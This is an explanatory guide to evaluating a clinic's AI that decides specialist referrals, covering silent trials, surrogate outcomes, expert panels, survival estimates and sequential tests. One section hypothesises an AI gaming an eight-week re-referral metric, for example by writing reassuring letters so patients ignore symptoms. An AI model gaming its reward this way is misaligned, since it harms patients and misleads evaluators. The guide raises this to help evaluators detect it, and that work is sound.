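Suppose the clinic's specialists give appointments to 1,000 patients a month, of whom 100 have a serious disease, and that serious disease is the only good reason for an appointment. A perfect AI would discharge the other 900 and see the 20 patients the specialists wrongly sent home. It would disagree with the specialists on 920 of 3,000 referrals, so its concordance would be only 69%, while an AI that copied all the specialists' decisions, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

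The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) makes the same point about medical tests. A new test may agree poorly with the old one because it is better or because it is worse, and no statistical method can determine which from the agreement figures alone. The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement alone. Like accuracy, overall agreement can be high even when an AI misses most of the rare harmful cases.

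### What the discordant cases show

Suppose the clinic revises its AI after the back-test and runs it in parallel for six months. The specialists discharge 12,000 patients, and the AI agrees with 95% of those discharges. It would have given the other 600 patients, about 100 a month, an appointment. It would also have discharged 600 patients whom the specialists chose to see.

| | Specialists discharged | Specialists gave an appointment |
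|---|---|---|
| AI would discharge | 11,400 patients, 90 late diagnoses | 600 patients, 18 serious diseases found |
| AI would give an appointment | 600 patients, 30 late diagnoses | 5,400 patients, not discharged by either |

The specialists missed 90 + 30 = 120 serious diseases, and the AI would have missed about 90 + 18 = 108. The difference between these totals depends only on the cases where the AI and the specialists disagreed, because the 90 shared errors cancel out. If the appointments had revealed 120 serious diseases instead of 18, the AI's rate would have been 1.75%, which is over the clinic's limit, even though it would still have agreed with the specialists in 95% of cases.

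McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. Let *b* be the number of diseases that only the specialists missed and *c* the number that only the AI missed. If the two were equally good, each of these errors would be as likely to fall on one side as the other. The test statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0

The statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so the clinic can't claim that its AI is better than the specialists. But McNemar's test looks for any difference and ignores the margin. To test for non-inferiority, the clinic needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates, which for *n* discharges is approximately:

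(*c* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*)/*n*

With *n* = 12,000, the AI's rate is 0.10 percentage points lower than the specialists', with an interval from 0.21 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The upper end is far below the margin of 0.5 points, so the AI passes.

Because both sides decide the same cases, this test can be much smaller than a randomised one. If each side missed five diseases per 2,000 discharges that the other caught, the clinic would need only 2,100 discharges for 90% power (10.5 × 0.005 / 0.005²), compared with 8,300 patients per group in the randomised test. However, this calculation assumes that every disease found at an appointment would have been diagnosed late if the AI had sent the patient home.

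In the discordant cases, the AI's 18 errors come to light at appointments, perhaps within weeks, while the specialists' 30 can take a year. Diseases that both miss are already counted in the specialists' total, so if the specialists miss 120, as they usually would in six months, the AI cannot have missed more than 120 + 18 = 138, or 1.15%. This would give the clinic an early indication that the AI was within the 1.5% limit, as long as the specialists' miss rate had not risen.

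### Where to spend follow-up and expert review

The clinic should focus most of its effort on the cases where the AI and the specialists disagreed. It should trace all 600 patients whom only the specialists discharged, including any diagnoses at other hospitals. It should also follow the 600 whom only the AI would have discharged, in case the specialists missed something at the appointment. While outcomes are pending, an expert panel can give a provisional verdict.

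Checking only the cases where the AI and the specialists disagree cannot establish how often the AI is wrong. In the example, the specialists made the same decision as the AI in 90 of its 108 errors. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone. One design it suggests is to apply the best available standard to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the calculation for the sampling.

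Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, used this design at a US virtual clinic. An AI made by K Health, which funded the research, questioned patients by chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw each patient by video. The two recommendations differed in 199 of the 461 visits and agreed in the other 262. At least two expert physicians reviewed each of the 199 visits and each of 85 chosen at random from the 262. The analysis weighted each of those 85 visits by 3.08 (262/85) so that together they represented all 262.

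In the weighted results, the reviewers rated the AI's recommendation better in 20.8% of visits, the physician's better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest. They judged about 13 of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful. In about eight of those visits, the physician's decision was also potentially harmful, so a second check by a similar physician might have missed the problem.

The physicians could scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, so the study was not a silent trial. The reviewers also knew which recommendations were the AI's, because they were formatted differently from the physicians'. The clinic could avoid this by rewriting both in the same format before review. Nobody followed up the patients either.

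The sample of concordant cases has to be large if harm is rare. If the clinic closely follows 100 of its 1,900 concordant discharges each month, each sampled case represents 19 discharges. After six months, the clinic would expect about five late diagnoses in the sample, representing about 95 among all concordant discharges. But a count of five is compatible with a true total from about 30 to 220, which would put the AI's overall rate between 0.4% and 2.0%. A sample of this size could reveal a large shared blind spot, or show that the clinic's records were missing many diagnoses. To show that the AI's overall rate is below 1.5%, the clinic would need outcomes for nearly all the patients, for example from a cancer registry.

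### What parallel running cannot show

When the specialists act differently from the AI, nobody sees what the AI's decision would have led to, as in a back-test. For example, an appointment might not have caught all 30 diseases that the specialists missed. *DEPLOYR* describes software that can randomise live cases to measure the effect of using a model.

Parallel running also cannot show how people will behave once they see or rely on the AI's decisions. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied this with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and responds with green, yellow or red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda randomly chose half its clinicians to see the alerts and ran the tool in shadow mode for the rest. Among those who saw the alerts, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%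 during the study, because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. A trial run entirely in shadow mode would have missed both that improvement and a problem with an earlier version, which clinicians used in only about 60% of visits and whose correct advice they often ignored.

Penda's clinicians still made every decision, and behaviour may change more when an AI has more autonomy. If the clinic's AI discharges patients by itself, specialists will stop reading those referrals, and family doctors may learn which wording gets their patients an appointment. Neither change can start during a parallel run, because the AI's decisions have no effect.

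### When the AI appears to have seen a danger

McCradden calls silent trials a low-risk way to test technology, and an AI whose decisions nobody sees cannot mislead a clinician. But if the AI correctly flags a possible cancer in a patient whom a specialist has just discharged, the clinic is withholding a warning that could help the patient. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent running complicates informed consent and equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which option is better that normally justifies a trial.

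One good reason to stay silent is that the AI is unproven, and acting on its false alarms could lead to needless biopsies. Another is that frequent interruptions would change the human decisions that the trial is meant to measure. At Penda, a clinician's failure to record vital signs could trigger a red alert by itself. Red alerts occurred in up to 45% of visits, so passing on each one would have ended the comparison between the two groups.

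These reasons weaken once there is evidence that the AI's warnings predict late diagnoses. The clinic's back-test had already suggested that patients the specialists discharged but the AI would have seen were about three times as likely to receive a late diagnosis as patients both would have discharged. It would be hard to defend waiting a year to find out which of the patients flagged by the AI had cancer.

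Before the silent trial starts, the clinic should decide which of the AI's warnings will be reviewed while it runs, who will review them and how quickly. For example, an independent specialist could review all 100 discordant discharges each month within a few days, mixed with the 100 randomly chosen concordant ones, without knowing which are which, and recall any patient whose discharge looked unsafe. At 20 minutes a case, roughly what Zeltzer and colleagues' reviewers spent, this would take about 67 hours a month. The clinic needs much of this review for its analysis anyway.

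Recalls can also make the specialists' record look better than it was, because finding a recalled patient's cancer early prevents a late diagnosis. The clinic should therefore count the case as a cancer that the specialists missed and the AI caught, while noting that it might not have surfaced within 12 months. If recalls keep confirming the AI's warnings, the clinic should end the silent trial early and show the warnings to its specialists, who would still make every decision.

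## Using early signals while outcomes are pending

The clinic waits 12 months to find out whether a discharge was safe, but some evidence arrives within weeks. A family doctor may refer the patient again, specialists can review the decision, and some patients complain. Each of these signals can replace the missing outcome only if a particular assumption holds.

| Early signal | Example at the clinic | What has to hold |
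|---|---|---|
| Intermediate event | The family doctor refers the patient again within eight weeks | The event captures the AI's whole effect on late diagnoses |
| Expert panel's verdict | Specialists judge the discharge unsafe | The clinic knows the panel's own error rates |
| Complaints and appeals | The patient asks for a second opinion | Harmed patients know about the error, and the clinic knows what share of them complain |
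| Partly matured follow-up | Late diagnoses in the first six months | Recent patients will go on to fare as earlier ones did |
| The AI's own confidence | The risk the AI assigned to each patient it discharged | Those risks still match what happens to patients |

A signal that counts against the AI needs less support than one in its favour. If re-referrals double, the clinic can return cases to the specialists at once, and a false alarm wastes only some of their time. Low re-referrals are evidence of safety only if the clinic has good reason to accept the assumption.

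### When an early event can replace the outcome

A surrogate outcome is an earlier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Some statisticians have asked only that the two be well correlated. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter standard, under which a test for a difference in the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. Let λ(*t*) be the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time *t*, *S* the surrogate's history up to then, and *w* the treatment, which at the clinic means whether the AI or a specialist decided. The main conditions are:

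- Capture: λ(*t* | *S*, *w*) = λ(*t* | *S*). For patients with the same surrogate history, it makes no difference to their risk who decided.
- Prediction: λ(*t* | *S*) ≠ λ(*t*). The surrogate carries some information about the outcome.

Old records make it easy to check whether a surrogate predicts the outcome. It is much harder to establish that the surrogate captures a treatment's full effect on the outcome, because the treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate.

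The classic failure of an early signal is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, but as *Preliminary report* (1989) explains, nobody knew whether suppressing these beats with drugs would reduce that risk. CAST enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly gave them the drug or a placebo. Judged by the surrogate, suppression of extra beats, the drugs had already worked. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs raised the risk in some other way, which the investigators could not identify.

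### Combining early signals into an index

One signal rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. The clinic would use past patients with complete outcomes to estimate:

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

Here *Y* is 1 if a late diagnosis followed and 0 if not, *s* stands for the early signals, and *x* stands for what the clinic knew about the patient beforehand. The clinic then averages μ separately over the AI's patients and the specialists' patients. The difference between the two averages estimates the AI's effect on late diagnoses.

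Suppose the clinic uses only re-referral within eight weeks. Family doctors re-refer 5% of the patients whom specialists discharge. Of those patients, 10% receive a late diagnosis, compared with 0.53% of the rest, which gives the usual 1% overall. If 6% of the AI's patients come back this way, the index is:

0.06 × 10% + 0.94 × 0.53% = 1.1%

After only eight weeks, the AI appears to be well within the 1.5% limit. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

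- Unconfoundedness: patients went to the AI or to specialists at random, or for reasons that the records contain.
- Surrogacy: re-referral satisfies Prentice's capture condition.
- Comparability: re-referral means the same for current patients as it did for past ones.

Randomising patients ensures unconfoundedness, but surrogacy could still fail. Suppose the AI tends to miss diseases that cause no symptoms for months. Patients with these diseases have no reason to see their doctor within eight weeks, so the rate of late diagnosis among patients without a re-referral is 1.2% instead of 0.53%. The AI's true overall rate is then 1.7%, which is over the limit, while the index still gives 1.1%.

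Athey and colleagues show that the three assumptions together have no testable implications when the outcomes come from one group of patients and the AI's decisions from another. Using more signals makes surrogacy more plausible because the signals then cover more routes to the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that even signals that cover every route can mislead if something unrecorded affects both the signals and the outcome. At the clinic, patients who see their doctor readily may be more likely to get a re-referral and may also get a diagnosis sooner. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the signal but worsens the outcome.

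The only direct check is to wait for the outcomes in some cases and compare them with the predictions. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, using the other three sites to link early results to later ones. The prediction was close to the effect measured over nine years, and its standard error for employment was 35% smaller. They propose building a library of indices of early results that have passed such checks in several studies, but it would contain nothing that a clinic introducing its first AI could use.

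Technology companies have the most experience with this method. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared an index with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because most tests found no significant effect. If Netflix had launched every change that the index clearly favoured, the two-month results would have supported 79% of those launches. The index would also have missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results supported.

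*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts who met to discuss practice at 15 online platforms. Most thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. But platforms usually stop obviously bad changes early, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. This lack of evidence matters more to a clinic than to a video service, because the clinic wants the index mainly to detect harm.

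### When the AI has learned to improve the signal

A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one when comparing cholesterol drugs. Handing decisions from specialists to an AI is also a change of treatment, so a surrogate that worked for the specialists needs to be validated again. The risk that it no longer predicts the outcome is greatest if the developer trained the AI to improve the surrogate itself.

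The clinic's specialists never tried to minimise re-referrals, so a re-referral usually meant that a patient was still unwell. If the developer rewards the AI for every patient who does not come back within eight weeks, the AI could earn that reward by discharging fewer sick patients. It could also discharge people who seldom see a doctor, however ill they are, or word its letters so reassuringly that patients ignore their symptoms. If re-referrals fall to 3%, the index falls to 0.8% and the AI appears safer than the specialists, but the true rate of late diagnosis may not have fallen, and the reassuring letters could raise it.

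Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming". A platform might find that users who are active after 7 days are still active after 60, and start sending a notification every 7 days. The notification raises activity on day 7 without creating the interest that used to explain it. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active.

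*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested decision rules against customers' revenue over 18 months. A rule optimised on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the true 18-month effect. A carefully built index can be much better than a raw early measure, but a developer could optimise an AI on the index too.

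The clinic can protect itself by withholding at least one signal from the developer and using it only for evaluation. It should also check the link between signal and outcome in patients the AI itself discharged, as soon as the first of them complete their 12 months.

### The verdict of an expert panel

An expert panel can judge a discharge within days. As in the parallel run, the panel should not know who made each decision or what happened to the patient afterwards. Two specialists should judge each case separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The panel judges only whether the discharge was reasonable given the referral, and a reasonable discharge can still end in a late diagnosis.

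When harm is rare, the panel's false alarms can drown out its correct ones. Suppose the panel objects to 80% of the discharges that will lead to a late diagnosis and to 5% of the harmless ones. If the AI's true rate is 1%, the panel will object to 5.75% of its discharges. If the true rate is 2%, it will object to 6.5%, so a doubling of harm barely changes the result. The clinic can correct for the panel's errors with a simple formula:

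*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Here *p* is the true rate of harmful discharges, and *q* is the share of all discharges the panel objects to. The panel objects to a share *h* of harmful discharges and a share *f* of harmless ones. With *q* at 5.75%, *h* at 80% and *f* at 5%, the formula gives a true rate of 1%. But if *f* were 4.5%, the same verdicts would mean a true rate of 1.7%, which is over the clinic's limit. The clinic can measure *f* by mixing in old cases with known outcomes, but it would need several thousand to tell 4.5% from 5%.

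A panel is therefore a poor way to measure a low rate of harm. It is better for comparing the AI with the specialists, because the panelists' false alarms should affect both about equally if they do not know who made each decision. Panelists can also explain why a particular decision went wrong, which a count of late diagnoses does not show. However, they have trained in the same way as the clinic's specialists and are likely to miss some of the same diseases.

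### Complaints and appeals

Complaints cost almost nothing to collect, but they come only from people who know that something went wrong and have the time and energy to object, so they can reveal little about the decisions nobody challenges. For example, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to the health-policy group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 81.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

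The 81.7% overturn rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it is not the error rate for all denials. Successful appeals amount to 9.6% of denials, and nobody reconsidered the 88.3% that went unchallenged. If an overturned denial counts as an error, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 81.7% too high an estimate for the unchallenged denials, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. Some reversals also result from new documents rather than a mistake in the first decision.

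KFF's figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut off payment for care after patients left hospital. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need such care. The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. If the plaintiffs' figures are right, we can learn almost nothing from appeals about the roughly 998 in every 1,000 denials that patients did not appeal.

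Appeals also reveal only wrongful refusals. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for care knows about the refusal, but nobody appeals against a loan or a treatment that was wrongly approved. At the clinic, a patient with an undetected cancer may be happy to be discharged and so not complain. The clinic should read every complaint to find specific faults, but to estimate an error rate it would also have to examine a random sample of the patients who did not complain.

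### Patients followed for only part of the year

Patients discharged six months ago have provided half of their evidence, and the clinic need not discard it. A survival curve combines patients with different lengths of follow-up by estimating the risk in each period from everyone followed through that period. With *n*<sub>k</sub> patients at the start of period *k* and *d*<sub>k</sub> late diagnoses during it, the estimated rate over the whole year is:

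1 − Π (1 − *d*<sub>k</sub>/*n*<sub>k</sub>)

Suppose the AI discharged four batches of 1,000 patients, 12, 9, 6 and 3 months ago.

| Months after discharge | Patients followed through the period | Late diagnoses | Risk in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 4,000 | 16 | 0.4% |
| 3 to 6 | 2,988 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 6 to 9 | 1,986 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 9 to 12 | 991 | 1 | 0.1% |

The curve gives a 12-month rate of 1.0%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 1.4%. Dividing all 30 diagnoses by all 4,000 patients would give 0.75%, which is too low because most patients still have months of follow-up left. Using only the oldest batch would also give 1.0%, but with a wider interval, from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

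The method assumes that recent patients will fare as earlier ones did. That assumption fails if the developer has updated the AI or a different kind of patient has started to arrive. The end of the curve also depends on very few people. Here, one diagnosis among 991 patients determines the estimate for the last three months, and if the oldest batch had reached only nine months, the curve would end at nine months.

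A comparison at six months also requires an assumption about later outcomes. Prentice notes that deaths in the first two years of a trial can stand in for all deaths only if the treatments no longer affect the death rate after that. An AI that misses slow-growing cancers might match the specialists for six months and do much worse in the next six. Late reporting can also make the most recent months look safer than they were. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the cancer registry lagged, so the investigators checked the records of every woman recalled for further tests.

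### Why unlabelled cases cannot reveal accuracy

When an AI assigns each patient a risk of late diagnosis, those risks also provide an estimate of the AI's error rate. If the average risk among 2,000 discharged patients is 0.9%, the expected number of late diagnoses is 18. This estimate is available immediately and covers every case, but it is accurate only if the assigned risks match the actual rates. An overconfident AI will underestimate its error rate.

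Past outcomes can show whether the risks used to be accurate. To know whether they still are, the clinic has to assume something about what has changed. Suppose 10% of the AI's past discharges were in its upper risk band, where 5.5% of patients had a late diagnosis, and 90% were in the lower band, where 0.5% did. The overall rate was 1%. This month, 11% are in the upper band. Two common assumptions lead to very different conclusions:

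- Covariate shift means that the mix of patients has changed but the risk within each band has not. The new rate is 0.11 × 5.5% + 0.89 × 0.5% = 1.05%.
- Label shift means that disease has become more or less common, but sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. In the past, 55% of sick patients and 9.5% of healthy ones were in the upper band. An upper band of 11% then requires 3.2% of patients to be sick.

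The same referrals could mean a rate well inside the clinic's limit or one more than twice as high. A third possibility is that the risk within each band has risen while the bands have stayed the same size, in which case nothing would look unusual. With more unlabelled referrals, the clinic could measure the 11% more precisely, but it could not choose between these explanations without some true outcomes or outside knowledge, such as whether family doctors have started using a new referral form.

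### Adding a few true outcomes to many predictions

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use predictions without having to trust them. Their method starts with the average prediction for a large group of cases and corrects it with the errors found in a small group whose true outcomes are known. *PERRY* (2025) writes the estimate of a mean as:

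*θ* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*<sub>j</sub>) + (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*(*X*<sub>i</sub>)]

The first sum covers the *N* cases that have only a prediction *f*, and the second covers the *n* cases that also have a true outcome *Y*.

Suppose the AI discharges 20,000 patients, and specialists fully examine a random audit sample of 2,000. They find serious disease in 24 of them, or 1.2%. As before, the clinic assumes that each case would have become a late diagnosis. A prediction model had given those 2,000 patients an average risk of 0.9% and the other 18,000 an average of 0.8%. The model's average was therefore 0.3 percentage points too low in the audit sample, so the corrected estimate for the other 18,000 is 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%.

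The interval is valid even if the model is poor, but a better model makes it narrower. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the number of true outcomes needed by a fraction of roughly *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. The audit sample alone would give the clinic a margin of error of about 0.48 percentage points. A model with an *R*² of 10% would reduce this to 0.46 points, and one with an *R*² of 50% to 0.36. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight, which the clinic can set low for a poor model so that its predictions don't widen the interval.

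Predictions explain little of the variation in outcomes when harm is rare. In the Swedish trial, the AI flagged 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk, and these contained 55.7% of the cancers found in the AI group. But the counts in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) imply an *R*² of only about 16%, because most of the flagged women had no cancer and many cancers were in women who weren't flagged. The clinic's model would probably do worse, since it has to find sick patients among those the AI has already judged safe.

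An audit of 200 patients would also be too small for the usual formulas, because it would find only about two cases of disease. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes saving effort by choosing which cases to label and which predictions to obtain within a single budget. But *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tests a related way of choosing cases, found that its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should on a dataset of rare events. For a clinic deciding whether patients are safe, a plain random sample is the better choice until such methods work reliably for rare harm.

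The audited patients must also come from the same population as the rest. If the clinic used last year's completed outcomes to correct this month's predictions, it would need no examinations, but it would be assuming that the model's errors have not changed. Auditing a sample of this month's patients avoids that assumption.

### The Swedish trial, early and late

MASAI, a breast-screening trial at four sites in south-west Sweden, now has both early and late results. After each examination, a computer randomly assigned the woman's images to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

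In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI score therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination, but radiologists made every decision to recall a woman or clear her.

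The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. While waiting for that result, the investigators used the number of cancers found at screening as an early safety signal. They expected about 5 per 1,000 women without AI, and could have halted the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 per 1,000. They checked this in the first 80,000 women and had a preliminary result in September 2022, within eight weeks of enrolling the last of that group.

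| Result | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, first 80,000 women | 6.1 per 1,000 | 5.1 per 1,000 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Cancers found at screening, all women | 6.4 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, all women | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

In the early check, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm, and the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern in all 106,000 women. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other.

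A health service that abandoned double reading based on the early check would have taken a serious risk. Finding more cancers is good only if they are dangerous, and part of the increase was in cancers that had not spread beyond where they began (60 against 38). Some of these might never have caused harm. In the AI group, 92% of examinations had only one radiologist reading them. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If the AI group had missed that many cancers and all of them had surfaced before the next screening, interval cancers would have risen by 25%, more than the 20% margin. Screening could still have found more cancers overall, because the AI was helping radiologists find others.

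Earlier technology had given reason for caution. In one study, older detection software found about a third more non-invasive cancers but no more invasive ones. Three-dimensional mammography finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but Lång and colleagues note that it has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

The late result, published in January 2026, was reassuring because the interval stayed just inside the margin. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), although they did not test these differences statistically. On this evidence, a service that switched in September 2022 would have made the right choice more than three years before the late result was published. Waiting also had a downside, because AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. But a service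 that switched then could not have known from the early results whether it was right. Those results justified continuing the trial, where follow-up would eventually reveal any harm, but were too weak to justify replacing double reading everywhere.

Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Prentice had used breast screening to show how strict the conditions for such a substitution are. He considered counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the excluded cancers were hardly ever fatal, yet narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer faced the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened.

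The trial also produced an early signal about wider autonomy. Among the 30,464 women in the early check with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, or one for every 5,000 examinations. Letting the AI clear these women without a radiologist would remove about two-thirds of the remaining readings, but screening would then have missed at least those six cancers. A health service would need a new trial with two years of follow-up to learn how many more would follow.

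## Sequential tests when outcomes arrive late

The clinic's committee will want to check results as they come in, but every check gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. A sequential test uses thresholds that account for this, so the committee can check repeatedly and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Most of these tests are designed for outcomes that arrive soon after decisions, and a 12-month delay removes much of their benefit.

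### How repeated checks create false passes

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considered trials of two equally good treatments in which investigators test for a difference at the 5% level each time more data arrive. The table shows how often at least one test falsely finds a difference, and the stricter level that would keep this overall risk at 5%.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false finding | Level needed at each check |
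|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The chance of a false finding is 37% with 100 checks and 100% with unlimited checks. About half of these false findings favour the new treatment, so ten checks would raise the clinic's risk of passing an AI whose performance is exactly at the margin from 2.5% to about 10%.

Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five analyses, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it missed the stricter 1.6% level set by the correction, so he judged it interesting but inconclusive. He also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had analysed interim results in 33 of them, while most had no rule for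 stopping.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. After each outcome, it compares how probable the results so far would be at two rates of harm. The clinic would use 1% for a good AI and 1.5% for a bad one. After *n* outcomes, of which *d* are late diagnoses, the ratio is:

Λ = (0.01/0.015)<sup>*d*</sup> × (0.99/0.985)<sup>*n* − *d*</sup>

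Each harmless case multiplies Λ by 1.005, and each late diagnosis multiplies it by 0.667. Let α be the accepted chance of passing the bad AI (2.5%) and β the accepted chance of failing the good one (10%). The rules are:

- Pass if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α = 36
- Fail if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α) = 0.103
- Otherwise, wait for the next outcome

An AI with no late diagnoses passes after 708 cases, and each late diagnosis adds about 80 more.

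| Cases with known outcomes | Pass with at most | Fail with at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 late diagnoses | 18 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 31 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 55 |

The sequential test needs about 3,100 cases on average to reach a verdict on an AI with a true rate of 1%, and about 1,950 at 1.5%. The fixed-size test against the same limit needed about 4,200. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) cites a proof by Wald and Wolfowitz that the sequential test has the lowest possible average number of cases at the two chosen rates. However, there is no maximum number of cases. If the true rate is about 1.2%, the average rises to about 4,000, and a test can by chance run far longer.

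Like the fixed-size test, Wald's test treats the specialists' 1% as known and unchanging. Only a randomised comparison avoids that assumption.

### Planned checks with an error budget

A group sequential test suits such a comparison. The committee looks at the results a few times, after large batches, and divides the permitted 2.5% risk of a false pass among those looks. An error-spending function sets how much of the risk the test may have used by each point. One family of such functions is:

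*f*(*t*) = α*t*<sup>ρ</sup>

Here *t* is the share of the planned information already collected, and ρ controls how much of the risk is saved for later. With ρ = 2 and four equally spaced checks, the clinic's cumulative risk would have been 0.16%, 0.63%, 1.41% and finally 2.5%. To pass at the first check, the AI's result would have had to be almost three standard errors better than the margin, compared with 1.96 in a single test.

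The popular O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which are very strict at first and close to the usual level at the end, increase the maximum sample size by only about 3%, according to *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2022). The clinic's maximum would rise from 8,300 to about 8,550 patients per group. Pocock's method, which is equally strict at every check, makes an early pass easier but needs a larger maximum. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) gives figures for a trial that would need 214 participants with a single analysis. With three checks, the maximum is 220 under O'Brien–Fleming and 250 under Pocock.

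Hampson and Jennison calculate how many participants sequential tests would save if outcomes were immediate. When the maximum sample size is 10% above that of a fixed-size test, the best designs use on average 24% fewer participants than the fixed-size test if they have two analyses, and 34% fewer if they have five.

Error spending lets the dates of the checks move if patients arrive faster or slower than expected. But the committee must not add a check because the last result was close to the boundary, since the error calculation assumes that results do not influence the schedule. Pocock also advises some secrecy about interim results, because investigators who see them may change their behavior. At the clinic, only the independent committee should see these results.

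### Tests that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid methods drop the schedule altogether. The basic tool is the e-value, a running score that can never be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the AI is unacceptable. The chance that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone looks:

P(*E*<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ 1/α for some *n*) ≤ α

Wald's ratio Λ is an e-value against any true rate of 1.5% or more, so the clinic could calculate Λ as before and pass the AI when it reaches 1/0.025 = 40. With no late diagnoses, the AI would pass after 729 cases instead of 708, but the committee could pause, continue after a run of late diagnoses or stop for any reason without raising the risk of a false pass above 2.5%. An AI with a true rate of 1% would pass after about 3,850 cases on average. The clinic would need a separate rule for when to stop testing a bad AI.

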